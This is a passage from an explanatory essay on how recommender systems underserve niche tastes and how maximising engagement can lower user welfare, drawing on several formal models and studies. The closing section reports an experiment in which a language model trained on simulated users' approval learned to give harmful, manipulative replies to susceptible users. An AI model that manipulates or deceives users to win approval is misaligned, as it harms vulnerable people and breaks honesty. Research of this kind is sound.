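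*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) describes an algorithm for this setting that explores in two ways. It gives each user random items to learn what they like, and it gives many users the same item to learn which of them are alike. The single-user model has no counterpart to the second kind of exploration.

Many systems represent users and items as embeddings, which are lists of numbers. In matrix factorisation, a common method, the system predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying each of the user's numbers by the matching number for the item and adding up the results. Training adjusts the numbers until the items a user chose score higher than items they did not choose. Films with overlapping audiences end up with similar numbers.

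These numbers can contain tastes that nobody labelled. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) showed this in *From Knots to Knobs*, using film ratings from the MovieLens website. They trained collaborative filtering models only on which films people had rated highly. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an embedding as a much longer list with only a few active entries, and compared those entries with tags that viewers had written. Some entries responded mainly to James Bond, Quentin Tarantino or the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Vague tags such as "boring" had no clear match.

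*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) found broad and narrow types of clothing in embeddings trained only on Amazon shoppers' interactions with products. But this works better for some categories than others. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025), the learned features matched horror and science fiction closely, but matched some other film genres much less well.

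Liking Studio Ghibli is quite similar to liking films from certain countries, so these results weaken the claim that a hidden category can't be discovered. But they provide little evidence about rare tastes, because Spišák and colleagues removed tags that appeared fewer than 100 times, and Alfasi and colleagues removed product categories with fewer than 40 items, which eliminated more than half of the original 1,051.

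### When few people share the taste

Collaborative filtering can lose rare tastes when it compresses the data. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) models a system that keeps only the strongest patterns in a table of users' ratings. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which reflects how much of the table it accounts for. The paper's theorem assumes that a majority and a minority like entirely different items, and that the system keeps every majority pattern and discards every minority one. Under these conditions, the system recommends every majority user their favourite item and every minority user a popular item they don't like.

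Suppose 90 users all like the same ten films, and 10 users all like a different ten. If each like counts as 1, the strength of each pattern is the square root of the product of users and films, which is 30 for the majority and 10 for the minority. With a cut-off of 20, the system ignores the minority's pattern, predicts that those users have no interest in any film, and breaks the tie by recommending popular ones. With a cut-off of 5, it serves all 100 users perfectly, even though the minority's clicks are no more accurate than before.

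Fedorova and colleagues also tested a recommender built on a small language model, using records from the book site Goodreads. Given a reader's history and four new books for young adults, the recommender had to pick the two that the reader had added to their shelf. At least one pick was right for 98.8% of the test readers, compared with the 83% expected from random picks.

The model did much worse with ten little-read authors whose books competed with those of popular authors. The published figures add up to 149 cases in which the reader had shelved the little-read book, and the model picked it in only 47 of them. Random picks would have included it half the time. So a recommender that does very well on average can do worse than random for some readers. However, Fedorova and colleagues chose these authors because the model usually missed their books, so the figure does not apply to niche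 readers in general.

Broader tests show milder effects. Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, call a user "niche" if the items they choose are less popular, on average, than those the median user chooses. They measured recall, the proportion of a user's withheld choices that appeared in the system's top 20 recommendations. The table shows their results for LightGCN, a neural-network collaborative filtering model.

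| Dataset | Recall, all users | Recall, niche users |
|---|---|---|
| Gowalla (places visited) | 18.1% | 20.1% |
| Yelp (businesses reviewed) | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Amazon (books reviewed) | 3.5% | 3.2% |

Niche users did worse only on the book data. A basic matrix factorisation model served them much worse on the same data, with a recall of 0.22% against 0.39% for all users. But half of all users count as niche by this definition, so the averages could hide a much smaller group that the system serves badly. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that one group of music listeners outside the mainstream got better predictions than mainstream listeners, while another got the worst predictions of any group.

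Data from enthusiasts seems to improve recommendations for others who share their rare taste. When Liu and colleagues added data from very active niche users, recall for niche users rose by up to 10%. On two of the three datasets, no other group's data helped niche users as much. A few people who watch many Colombian films could therefore make the system more useful to someone who has just discovered those films.

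The closest real counterpart to the user in the model may be a listener who wants music from their own country. In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) studied what happens over time as recommendations shape the listening data a system learns from. Most of the recommendation models they tested reduced the proportion of local music. Listeners from less represented countries, such as Finland, were affected most in the long term.

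The choice of algorithm also matters here. *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which a neural network recommended less local music than people normally listened to. An older method, which recommends items similar to those a user already likes, recommended more in most countries.

### What descriptions can add

Collaborative filtering has little data on a film that hardly anyone has watched, but the film may still have a description. That could be enough for the user in the model, since a description of a Colombian film will often mention Colombia. *Fusion and Alignment Enhancement with Large Language Models for Tail-item Sequential Recommendation* (2026) describes a typical method. A language model turns each item's category and description into a list of perhaps 1,536 numbers, which the recommender compresses to 64 or 128 and combines with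 what it has learned from behaviour. The text is more reliable than behaviour for rarely chosen items but less informative for popular ones.

Music recommenders can use sound in a similar way. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) describes a method that learns features from audio, lyrics and listening records without using genre labels. In its example, a song with a particular feature was about 14 times more likely than chance to belong to the matching genre. Recommenders can use such features when labels are missing or poor, as is often the case for new songs.

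Recent papers report large relative gains for rarely chosen items. On a dataset of beauty products, *PACERec* (2026) scores 0.0452 for such items on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.0096 for the best of four earlier methods that do not use a language model. *LLMDiRec* (2026) reports a rise from 0.0028 to 0.0048 on Yelp data. These scores are still very low, but the tests are harsh because they count a recommendation as wrong if the user chose something else, even if they would have enjoyed the recommended item.

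Recommenders also remain worse at finding rarely chosen items than other items. *LLM-I2I* (2025), which uses a language model to improve a smaller recommender, raised recall for rarely chosen items by 61% on an industrial dataset. But in one set of its results, recall was still 2.3% for these items, compared with 6.2% for the others.

Language models may also know little about an obscure book from its title alone. *RRCM* (2026) reports that letting the model look up information about items especially helps with the least-read books on Goodreads. The evidence on whether language models favour popular items is mixed. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) finds that this bias persists, while *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which it was weaker than in traditional recommenders.

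A more basic problem is that these tests measure how well a system recommends rare items, not how well it serves people with rare tastes. Someone with ordinary tastes may sometimes choose an obscure film, and well-known films may contain the unusual thing another person is looking for. The word "niche" can also mislead. *MemRec* (2026) reports a 91% improvement for "niche" users from adding other people's data to a language-model recommender, but it uses the word for people with little recorded activity, whose tastes may be entirely conventional.

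Embeddings also have a mathematical limit, which Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derive for search engines. Suppose a system with *n* items must be able to return every possible set of *k* items, and the match scores of the items in the set must exceed all others by at least 2γ. The embedding then needs at least

ln(number of possible sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

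numbers. The same argument applies to a recommender that scores items in this way, with the user's embedding in place of the search query. For lists of 20 from a million items, and the value of γ = 0.1 that Weller and colleagues use, the formula gives 98. An embedding of 64 numbers therefore cannot produce some of those lists, however good its training data.

Most of these sets of 20 would appeal to nobody, so we cannot tell from the theorem how many users lose out. A user whose taste is not captured by the learned features is in much the same position as the one who wanted Spanish films from a service that recorded only genres. The system can still help such users to the extent that its learned features happen to correlate with what they want.

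## Why can raising engagement lower a user's satisfaction?

People sometimes keep watching after they have stopped wanting to. A recommender that treats watching as a sign of satisfaction will then serve more of whatever keeps them there, even if it has the right categories and records every view correctly. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem and compares the platform to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

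Like that host, the platform in the model wants to make its users as well off as possible, but it can observe only how long they stay.

### Two selves in one session

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who looks at one item after another, with two selves sharing control over when to stop. The reflective self considers whether staying is worthwhile. They measure the user's utility by this self's preferences. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

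Three quantities describe the content. Its value, *v*, is the average benefit of an item while the reflective self is still interested. Its span, *q*, is the probability after each item that the reflective self wants another. Its "moreishness", *p*, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. A fourth, *W*, is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.

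A session has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, each item adds *v* − *W* on average, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items. After that the user gets nothing more from the content but can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This second phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of them costs *W* in lost time. Adding the phases gives

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

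expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

If the expected utility of a visit is negative, the reflective self keeps the user away, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9. If the content isn't moreish at all, the user looks at ten items and gains 0.5 from each, for a total of 5. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

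| Moreishness | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | – | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would last 19 items and leave the user worse off by 4, so the user stays away.

Session length rises with moreishness as long as the user keeps visiting, so a platform that maximises session length will raise moreishness until a visit is worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whatever the values of *v* and *q*, provided the user would visit at all without the moreishness. If the platform raises moreishness any further, the user quits "cold turkey". The platform would see steady improvement in its data, followed by a sudden collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this explains why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are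 often the heaviest users, but they give no figures on how common this is.

At 15 items per session, the user is exactly as well off as without the service. They lose 5 per session compared with the same service at zero moreishness, which the platform could have offered. More data on session lengths will not reduce that loss.

### When engagement and satisfaction rise together

The platform could also have reached 15 items by offering content that held the user's interest for longer. If *q* rises from 0.9 to 14/15 and moreishness stays at zero, the user wants all 15 items and gains 7.5. The average session length is the same as in the case where they gain nothing.

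Even the full distribution of session lengths can't, in general, separate those two cases, because *p* and *q* affect session length in exactly the same way. Content with a span of 0.9 and a moreishness of 0.5 produces the same distribution as content with a span of 0.5 and a moreishness of 0.9. If each item is worth 6, the user gains 49 per session from the first kind and 1 from the second.

Moreishness can benefit the user, since content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable. Kleinberg and colleagues consider content whose value rises with its moreishness. If *v* is 1.5 + *p* in the example above, utility rises from 5 to a peak of 9.7 at a moreishness of 0.68, where sessions last about 12 items. Up to that point, maximising engagement is good for the user. But sessions keep getting longer until moreishness reaches 0.93, where they last 24 items and utility has fallen to zero.

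Engagement and utility can also diverge when the impulsive self plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. They illustrate the second case with a long series of instructional videos that teaches what one short video could. Suppose the videos have no moreishness, and the platform switches from content with a span of 0.9 and a value of 1.5 to content with a span of 0.95 and a value of 1.2. Sessions double from 10 items to 20, but utility falls from 5 to 4, and better self-control would not prevent the loss.

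Maximising engagement does little harm if a platform's content has little moreishness and roughly equal value. Kleinberg and colleagues liken such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. Their theorem implies that if moreishness never exceeds 0.1, all values lie within 0.05 of 1.5, and the best content gives sessions of ten items, the user loses at most about 1.2 out of a utility of roughly 5.

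The number of recommendations on the screen also affects engagement and satisfaction. In an extension of the model, the user chooses the next item from several previews, any of which can tempt the impulsive self. If each preview independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of ten will is about 65%. More choice also gives the reflective self better options, so some extra choice can benefit the user. In the cases that Kleinberg and colleagues calculated, the number of options that maximised engagement tended to be higher than the number that was best for the user, though they also found a counterexample.

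### When the proxy omits something that matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a more general reason for such losses, which does not depend on users being impulsive. They describe the world by *L* attributes, all of which a person values, but the proxy covers only some of them. Because resources are limited, beyond a certain point one attribute can improve only if another gets worse. The system keeps improving the proxy even when this worsens the attributes the proxy omits.

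Their example is a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality. If those two start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, the total is 16. Shifting resources towards the proxy helps at first, and the total reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement quality are each at 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. Users lose more than this, because they don't benefit from the revenue. Without it, the total falls from 15 to 7.1.

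The loss in this example has a limit, because an attribute below zero would use up resources again. The main theorem covers cases in which lowering an attribute always frees resources for the others. It has two further conditions:

- For any level of utility, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than that level. In mathematical terms, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility must be compact.
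- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

Under these conditions, fully optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes true utility below any given level. This holds for every optimisation method, because it follows from where the proxy is highest.

Diminishing returns are a typical reason the compactness condition holds. Suppose someone has two free hours each evening to divide between an app and their friends, and their utility is the sum of the logarithms of the hours spent on each. An hour of each gives a utility of 0. A system that maximises time on the app might leave ten minutes for friends, which gives −1.2, or one minute, which gives −3.4. As the time with friends approaches zero, utility falls without limit, although time on the app cannot exceed two hours.

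The theorem fails if the trade-off stays constant. For example, if every unit of diversity lost brings one unit of engagement, and the user values the two equally, optimising engagement leaves total utility unchanged. The loss is also limited if the omitted attributes can't fall far. A feed can't be less diverse than one that covers a single topic, so the theorem gives no reason to expect unlimited harm from reduced diversity. The user in this model also can't leave, whereas the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model leaves as soon as utility turns negative.

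Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to prevent the loss. If the system keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. Alternatively, people can keep changing the proxy to cover the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible outcome. But a recommender's operator may not know what the proxy omits, which the first method requires, or which attributes currently add the most utility, which the second requires.

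### Which kind of Goodhart's law is this?

Both results are examples of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a simpler version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, shown here with invented examples from recommenders.

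| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also selects for error | The films with the best click averages are partly just lucky |
| Extremal | The proxy works in the normal range but not at extreme values | An hour of watching indicates enjoyment, and six hours indicate something else |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal | Autoplay raises watch time without improving the videos |
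| Adversarial | Other people exploit the proxy for their own ends | Creators pad their videos because the system rewards length |

When only moreishness changes, the two-selves model best fits the causal variant. Session length has two causes, interest and impulse, and the platform increases impulse, which does not benefit the user. When value rises with moreishness, the failure is closer to the extremal variant, because engagement is a good guide only up to a point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is also mostly extremal, since small improvements in the proxy can help while large ones do harm. Neither model covers the adversarial variant, because neither includes creators who game the system.

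Goodhart's law can also be classified by how bad the outcome is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing the proxy further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. Which case applies depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal is extreme. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign case, in which the proxy becomes less and less informative but the goal still rises.

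In the benign case, the goal and the error both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. If the two are independent and the goal has four times the variance of the error, then among options that score above some very high value *m* on the proxy, the goal averages about 0.8*m*. Selecting for a high proxy still raises the goal, but by less than it raises the proxy. In the strong case, very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal, and these errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting for ever higher scores then drives the goal towards its minimum.

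In a recommender, a few items with an enormous pull unrelated to their value may therefore do more damage than small errors everywhere, because those items will fill the top of the ranking. The two-selves model gives a similar result when only moreishness varies, because the most engaging content lowers utility to the minimum the user will accept.

### Why a user might not leave

The user in the two-selves model can't stop once they have started, but they know what a visit will be worth on average and stay away if it isn't worthwhile. As a result, they never do worse on average than they would without the service. A user can remain worse off than that only if they misjudge what they are getting, act out of habit or lack a good alternative.

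A small misjudgement of moreishness can leave a user worse off. In the example above, someone who thinks moreishness is 0.8 expects to gain 1 per visit, but if it is really 0.9, they lose 4. Experience might correct the mistake, but only if they connect how they feel later with the time they spent. In some settings, the user also has to spend time or effort before they can judge the result. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* gives the example of someone who drives through traffic to a highly rated restaurant and wishes they had gone to a nearby café. They can ignore the next recommendation, but they have already spent the evening on this one.

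In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) model a user who does not plan ahead. Each option has a level of enrichment (its real value to the user) and a level of temptation (its immediate appeal). The user picks the option with the highest score, which is λ times enrichment plus (1 − λ) times temptation. They always have one alternative outside the service. The following invented example sets λ to 0.25.

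| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Celebrity gossip clip | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Reading a book instead | 5 | 2 | 2.75 |

If the service recommends only the documentary, the user watches it and gains 8. If it adds the gossip clip, the user watches that instead and gains 1, which is less than the 5 they would have gained from the book. In standard models an extra recommendation can't hurt, because the user can ignore it. Anwar and colleagues point out that the loss in their model has no limit. The loss can also recur for as long as the service has new clips, because this user never decides in advance whether to open the app.

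Recommending only the most enriching items doesn't solve the problem, because users may not watch them. One member of the team ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. They eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight, when they had little else to do. If the alternative in the table were as tempting as the gossip clip, the user would skip the documentary, and the service would do better to offer something a little less enriching and much more appealing.

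Anwar and colleagues tested this in simulations with 1,000 users. When the service's items were generally more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives, ranking by clicks served users better than ranking by their ratings, because it kept them away from worse activities. When the items were instead more tempting and less enriching than the alternatives, ranking by clicks kept users from better activities. So engagement can be good or bad for users, depending on what it replaces. By design, a typical simulated user gives temptation three times as much weight as enrichment.

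Habit can keep people using a service even when part of them knows it is bad for them. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates users whose choices combine planning with habits learned from past rewards. A short visit has a 50% chance of turning into prolonged use, which has unpleasant after-effects. When the recommender maximised engagement, most simulated users who found nearly all the content addictive settled into overuse, while those who found little of it addictive gradually left. Few in either group settled into moderate use. The data are entirely synthetic, but the results show how harm can persist when users lack the foresight that protects them in the two-selves model.

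Evidence from real viewing records is harder to interpret. In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) use a theory in which past consumption of an addictive good makes people want more of it now. They fitted it to records of short-video viewing, including about a million views by 10,000 volunteers. On average, earlier watching in a session was associated with a stronger response to the current video. This association peaked after 6.7 minutes in one dataset and 4.9 minutes in the other, before fatigue set in. It was close to zero for people who rarely watched and strongest for those who watched a moderate amount.

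These results reveal little about satisfaction, because Xu and colleagues measure utility as the predicted chance of a click plus the share of the video watched, which are both forms of engagement. The study also doesn't test for habits that last from day to day, because its measure of past watching resets after an hour's break. Within a session, each successive term in that measure has a tenth of the weight of the one before, so a single video accounts for almost all of it. The study does suggest that fatigue naturally limits viewing. Xu and colleagues note that a platform could use their method to schedule videos so that adult users don't reach the point of burnout, which would weaken that limit.

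*Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compares people's survey answers with records of their TikTok use. The researchers surveyed 1,590 people and obtained usage data from 107 of them. Those whose answers indicated a high likelihood of addiction spent more time on TikTok and returned to it sooner. But a model using only basic usage data identified them with only moderate success, scoring at least 0.55 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Evidently, some heavy users don't have a problem with the app, which is consistent with the argument that long sessions can reflect either interest or impulse.

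A user may also stay because they have nothing better to do. If *W* in the original example is 0.5 instead of 1, the platform can raise moreishness to 20/21 before the user quits, and the longest session they will tolerate doubles from 15 items to 30. Their utility is again zero, but relative to a poorer alternative. The service may have made that alternative worse, for example if the user's friends have all moved their conversations onto the service. Such a user would be worse off if they left, even if they were better off before the service existed.

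## Who loses when the average user gains?

The two-selves model describes one user, but platforms usually judge a change by its effect on the average user. That average can rise while some people lose. It can also look good while a few people get far less than the platform could have given them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies this second case. It considers a service that offers popular items, which please everyone moderately, and niche items, which please a few people greatly and put most people off.

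### Why the niche items disappear

In each round, the service recommends two items, and the user picks one of them or does something else. A popular item has the same base value for everyone, which is 1 in the paper's main calculations. A niche item has a base value of (1 − *p*)/*p* for a fraction *p* of users and −1 for the rest, which averages zero across users. Doing something else has a base value of zero. Each round adds a random amount, zero on average, to each option's base value, and the user picks the option with the highest total.

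This is the multinomial logit model, a standard description of choice in economics. If the two items have base values *V*₁ and *V*₂, then

chance of engagement = (exp *V*₁ + exp *V*₂) / (1 + exp *V*₁ + exp *V*₂)

expected utility = ln(1 + exp *V*₁ + exp *V*₂).

If 1% of users are niche users, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them, and the formulas give these figures.

| List | User | Chance of engagement | Expected utility |
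|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular items | Anyone | 84.5% | 1.86 |
| One of each | Most users | 75.5% | 1.41 |
| One of each | Niche user | Almost 100% | 99 |

Users in this model always pick what is best for them at that moment, never clicking out of impulse or curiosity, so their choices correctly show which option they prefer, but not by how much. A niche user who finds something worth 99 adds only 15.5 percentage points to engagement, because engagement can't exceed 100%, whereas utility has no upper limit.

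The platform maximises total engagement over time, using a discount factor δ that gives each round δ times the weight of the one before. With a δ of 0, it counts only engagement with the current list, and with a δ of 0.99, it takes roughly the next hundred rounds into account. Besbes and colleagues prove that for any δ below 1, if *p* is small enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing a niche item to anyone.

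The proof compares a loss in engagement with a possible gain. The first mixed list lowers engagement by 8.9 percentage points for nearly every user. In return, the platform can gain at most 15.5 points per round from the fraction *p* who turn out to be niche users. As *p* shrinks, the total gain from these users goes to zero, but the loss does not shrink.

Under this policy, the platform never identifies the niche users. When offered two popular items, they engage in 84.5% of rounds, exactly like everyone else, so even an unlimited record of their choices would not distinguish them. The recommender in the first section stopped recommending documentaries because one unlucky film gave a misleading result. This policy, by contrast, correctly accounts for the fact that some users would love the niche items, but trying to identify those users would lose more engagement than it gained.

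### Trying one of each

Besbes and colleagues propose a different policy, called PEAR (Posterior-based Exploration-driven Adaptive Recommendations). It starts by showing every user one popular and one niche item. It also estimates the probability that each user is a niche user, starting at *p* and updating after each choice according to Bayes' rule. If the estimate for a user falls below *p*, PEAR shows that user only popular items from then on.

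Let ρ₁ be the chance that a niche user picks the niche item from a mixed list, and ρ₂ the chance that another user does. After *S* rounds in which the user picked the niche item and *F* rounds in which they didn't, the estimate is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (ρ₂/ρ₁)^*S* × ((1 − ρ₂)/(1 − ρ₁))^*F*).

When *p* is 1%, ρ₂ is 9% and ρ₁ is almost exactly 1. A single refusal therefore almost proves that the person isn't a niche user, and it would take 41 niche choices to outweigh it. Most users see a mixed list once or twice, 1.1 times on average, and get popular items from then on. Niche users almost never refuse, so they keep getting mixed lists.

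The next table compares PEAR with showing only popular items. The changes in engagement and utility come from Besbes and colleagues and hold in the limit as *p* goes to zero. The last column is a further calculation from their formulas.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility | PEAR also wins on engagement if niche users exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% | – (never) |
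| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% | 5.9% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% | 0.63% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% | 0.063% |

With a δ of 0.99, the platform loses about one click in 850 and raises average utility by more than half, without measuring utility. It loses so few clicks because a list has room for more than one item, so a user who dislikes the niche item can still choose a popular one.

### Who gets the 53%?

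Users outside the niche group lose, but only slightly. If *p* is 1% and δ is 0.99, PEAR raises a niche user's utility per round from 1.86 to 99, while everyone else loses about 0.3% because of the mixed lists at the start. Average utility rises by 52%, and the niche users account for slightly more than all of that gain. The published 53.4% is the limit as the niche group shrinks to nothing and the value of a niche item to each member grows without bound.

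The size of the gain depends on the assumption that niche items have an average value of zero, which means the 1% of users who like them must value them very highly. If a niche item were worth 5 to those users instead of 99, and PEAR used the corresponding probabilities, average utility would rise by only about 1.3%. About 5% of niche users would also refuse a niche item by chance early enough for PEAR to drop niche items from their lists permanently, so PEAR would fail some of the people it is meant to help.

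Besbes and colleagues also test a setting in which the platform knows none of these values. It uses a simpler policy, showing mixed lists for a fixed number of rounds and then committing to whichever type the user chose more often. The value of niche items now varies continuously between users, following a Pareto distribution. Depending on the distribution's shape, the share of users who would rather have a typical niche item than do something else ranges from 37% to below 8%. When that share is small, the results resemble those in the table, with slightly less engagement and much more utility than under the popular-only policy. But the test keeps the assumption that produces the large gain, which is that the average value of niche items is fixed at zero. When fewer people like the niche items, those who do must therefore like them more.

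The theorem's scope is also limited. With a δ of 0.99, showing only popular items stops being the best policy for engagement once niche users make up more than about 0.6% of the population. At 1%, PEAR brings in slightly more engagement than the popular-only policy, because niche users who find what they want almost always click. A patient platform that optimised only for engagement would therefore try to identify niche users. A platform that fills each list with the items with the highest predicted engagement today would never do so, and Besbes and colleagues say that most recommenders rank items in roughly this way. In the model, short-sightedness causes more of the harm than optimising for engagement itself, except when the niche group is very small.

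The search would take longer if there were many niches. Besbes and colleagues leave that case to future work, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Testing 100 niches one at a time would take about 110 mixed lists per user, with engagement down by around a tenth throughout. A user whose niche was tested halfway through would wait for about 55 lists.

Whether the popular-only policy harms niche users depends on the baseline. It gives them a utility of 1.86 per round, and they would get zero with no recommender, so they still benefit from the service. But they get 97 less per round than they would under PEAR, for as long as they stay. A random recommender that filled each place with a popular or a niche item with equal chance would give them about 75 per round, but it would lower everyone else's utility from 1.86 to 1.31.

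### A change that helps nine users in ten

Niche users in that model miss out on a benefit, but a platform can also make some users worse off than before by improving its service for the rest. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the conflict between the two selves varies from person to person. Some people have trouble with nuts and others don't. They do not work out what happens when a platform serves both kinds of people the same content, but their formulas for utility and session length make it easy to calculate.

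Suppose a video service can adjust how strongly each video builds suspense about the next. Call this strength *z*, between 0 and 1. Everyone enjoys the suspense, so the value of a video is 1.5 + 0.5*z*. As in the earlier example, the span is 0.9 and a user's time is worth 1 per video elsewhere. The suspense has no other effect on 90% of users, so their utility is 5 + 5*z*. For the other 10%, it also gives the videos a moreishness of *z*, so their utility is 5 + 5*z* − *z*/(1 − *z*).

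| Suspense (*z*) | Utility, 90% of users | Utility, 10% of users | Mean utility | Mean session length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.55 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| 0.85 | 9.3 | 3.6 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
| 0.90 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| 0.95 | 9.8 | 0 (they stay away) | 8.8 | 9.0 |

Raising suspense from zero to 0.85 increases mean utility by 74% and mean session length, the proxy for utility, by 6%. Yet utility falls from 5 to 3.6 for one user in ten. These users are still better off than without the service, but much worse off than at 0.55, the best setting for them.

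The sessions of the users hurt by the change have grown from 10 videos to nearly 16, while everyone else's have stayed at 10. All of the extra engagement therefore comes from the users who were hurt, and a platform that treats long sessions as a sign of satisfaction would conclude that they are its most satisfied users.

A platform that maximised mean session length would raise the suspense to about 0.905, where the minority gets nothing from a visit. Maximising a perfect measure of mean satisfaction would not protect them either. Among settings that keep everyone on the service, mean utility is highest at 0.86, where the minority gets a utility of 3.2. Above 0.93, mean utility is higher still, because the minority has left and no longer limits how much suspense the others can have. The operator can avoid this only by giving losses to the worst-served group more weight than they have in the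 average.

Choosing a separate setting for each person could help both groups if the operator knew each person's utility. It could then give the minority a setting of 0.55 and everyone else nearly 1. If it personalised by session length instead, it would push the minority to 0.905 and leave them with no benefit. The majority watch ten videos at any setting, so the operator would have no reason to improve their feed.

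### Simulations with only one kind of user

A researcher who simulated this service with a single kind of user would miss the problem. If every simulated user had the average moreishness at a suspense of 0.85, which is 0.085, each would have a utility of 9.2 and watch 10.1 videos, and the change would look good for everyone. The true mean utility is lower, at 8.7, because unwanted viewing grows much faster at high moreishness than at low.

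Many simulations of recommenders use the same choice model, a rule for how people pick from a list, for all users. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, tested how well such rules reproduce what individuals watched. They took the ratings of 2,461 people on the MovieLens website from 2008 to 2010, trained recommenders on the first year, and simulated the next two years in 24 steps of 30 days. At each step, a recommender offered every simulated user ten films, the user picked some according to the rule, and the recommender retrained on those picks. The researchers then compared the mix of genres each simulated user chose with the mix the real person chose.

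Researchers tried 14 rules with each of five recommenders. For a common recommender, which suggests films similar to those a user already likes, the best rule strongly favoured the top of the list. Yet that rule was the closest match for only 25.8% of users and the worst for 5.7%. Another common rule, under which everyone takes the top two recommendations, was the closest match for 3.2%.

Those percentages exaggerate the differences somewhat, because several of the 14 rules are near copies of one another and split the users between them. Ungruh and colleagues also gave each user the rule that had matched them best with one recommender, and tested this "mosaic" with the other four. It matched real behaviour slightly better than any single rule with three of them, but not with the one that picked films at random. With one of the three, for instance, the average match rose from 0.873 to 0.878,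 where 1 is perfect.

The study shows that a rule can be best on average and still describe some people poorly. It measures realism, not harm, so it doesn't show that earlier simulations overlooked anyone who was badly served. Even the best combination picked a film that the person actually watched and liked that month only about 4% of the time. Simulations of this kind can therefore support claims about the general direction of a user's viewing, but hardly any about what happens to a particular person.

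### When the system can tell users apart

In the suspense example, the minority suffers from a setting chosen for everyone. But a chatbot can give each person a different answer, so one trained on users' approval can learn to treat susceptible people worse while treating everyone else well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this behaviour in an experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

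The researchers started with a language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. The model talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the model on this feedback and repeated the process several times. The conversations included requests for personal support, questions about whether to do something risky, political discussions and attempts to make a booking. In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user could be won over by harmful replies, and the model learned to give them within a few cycles.

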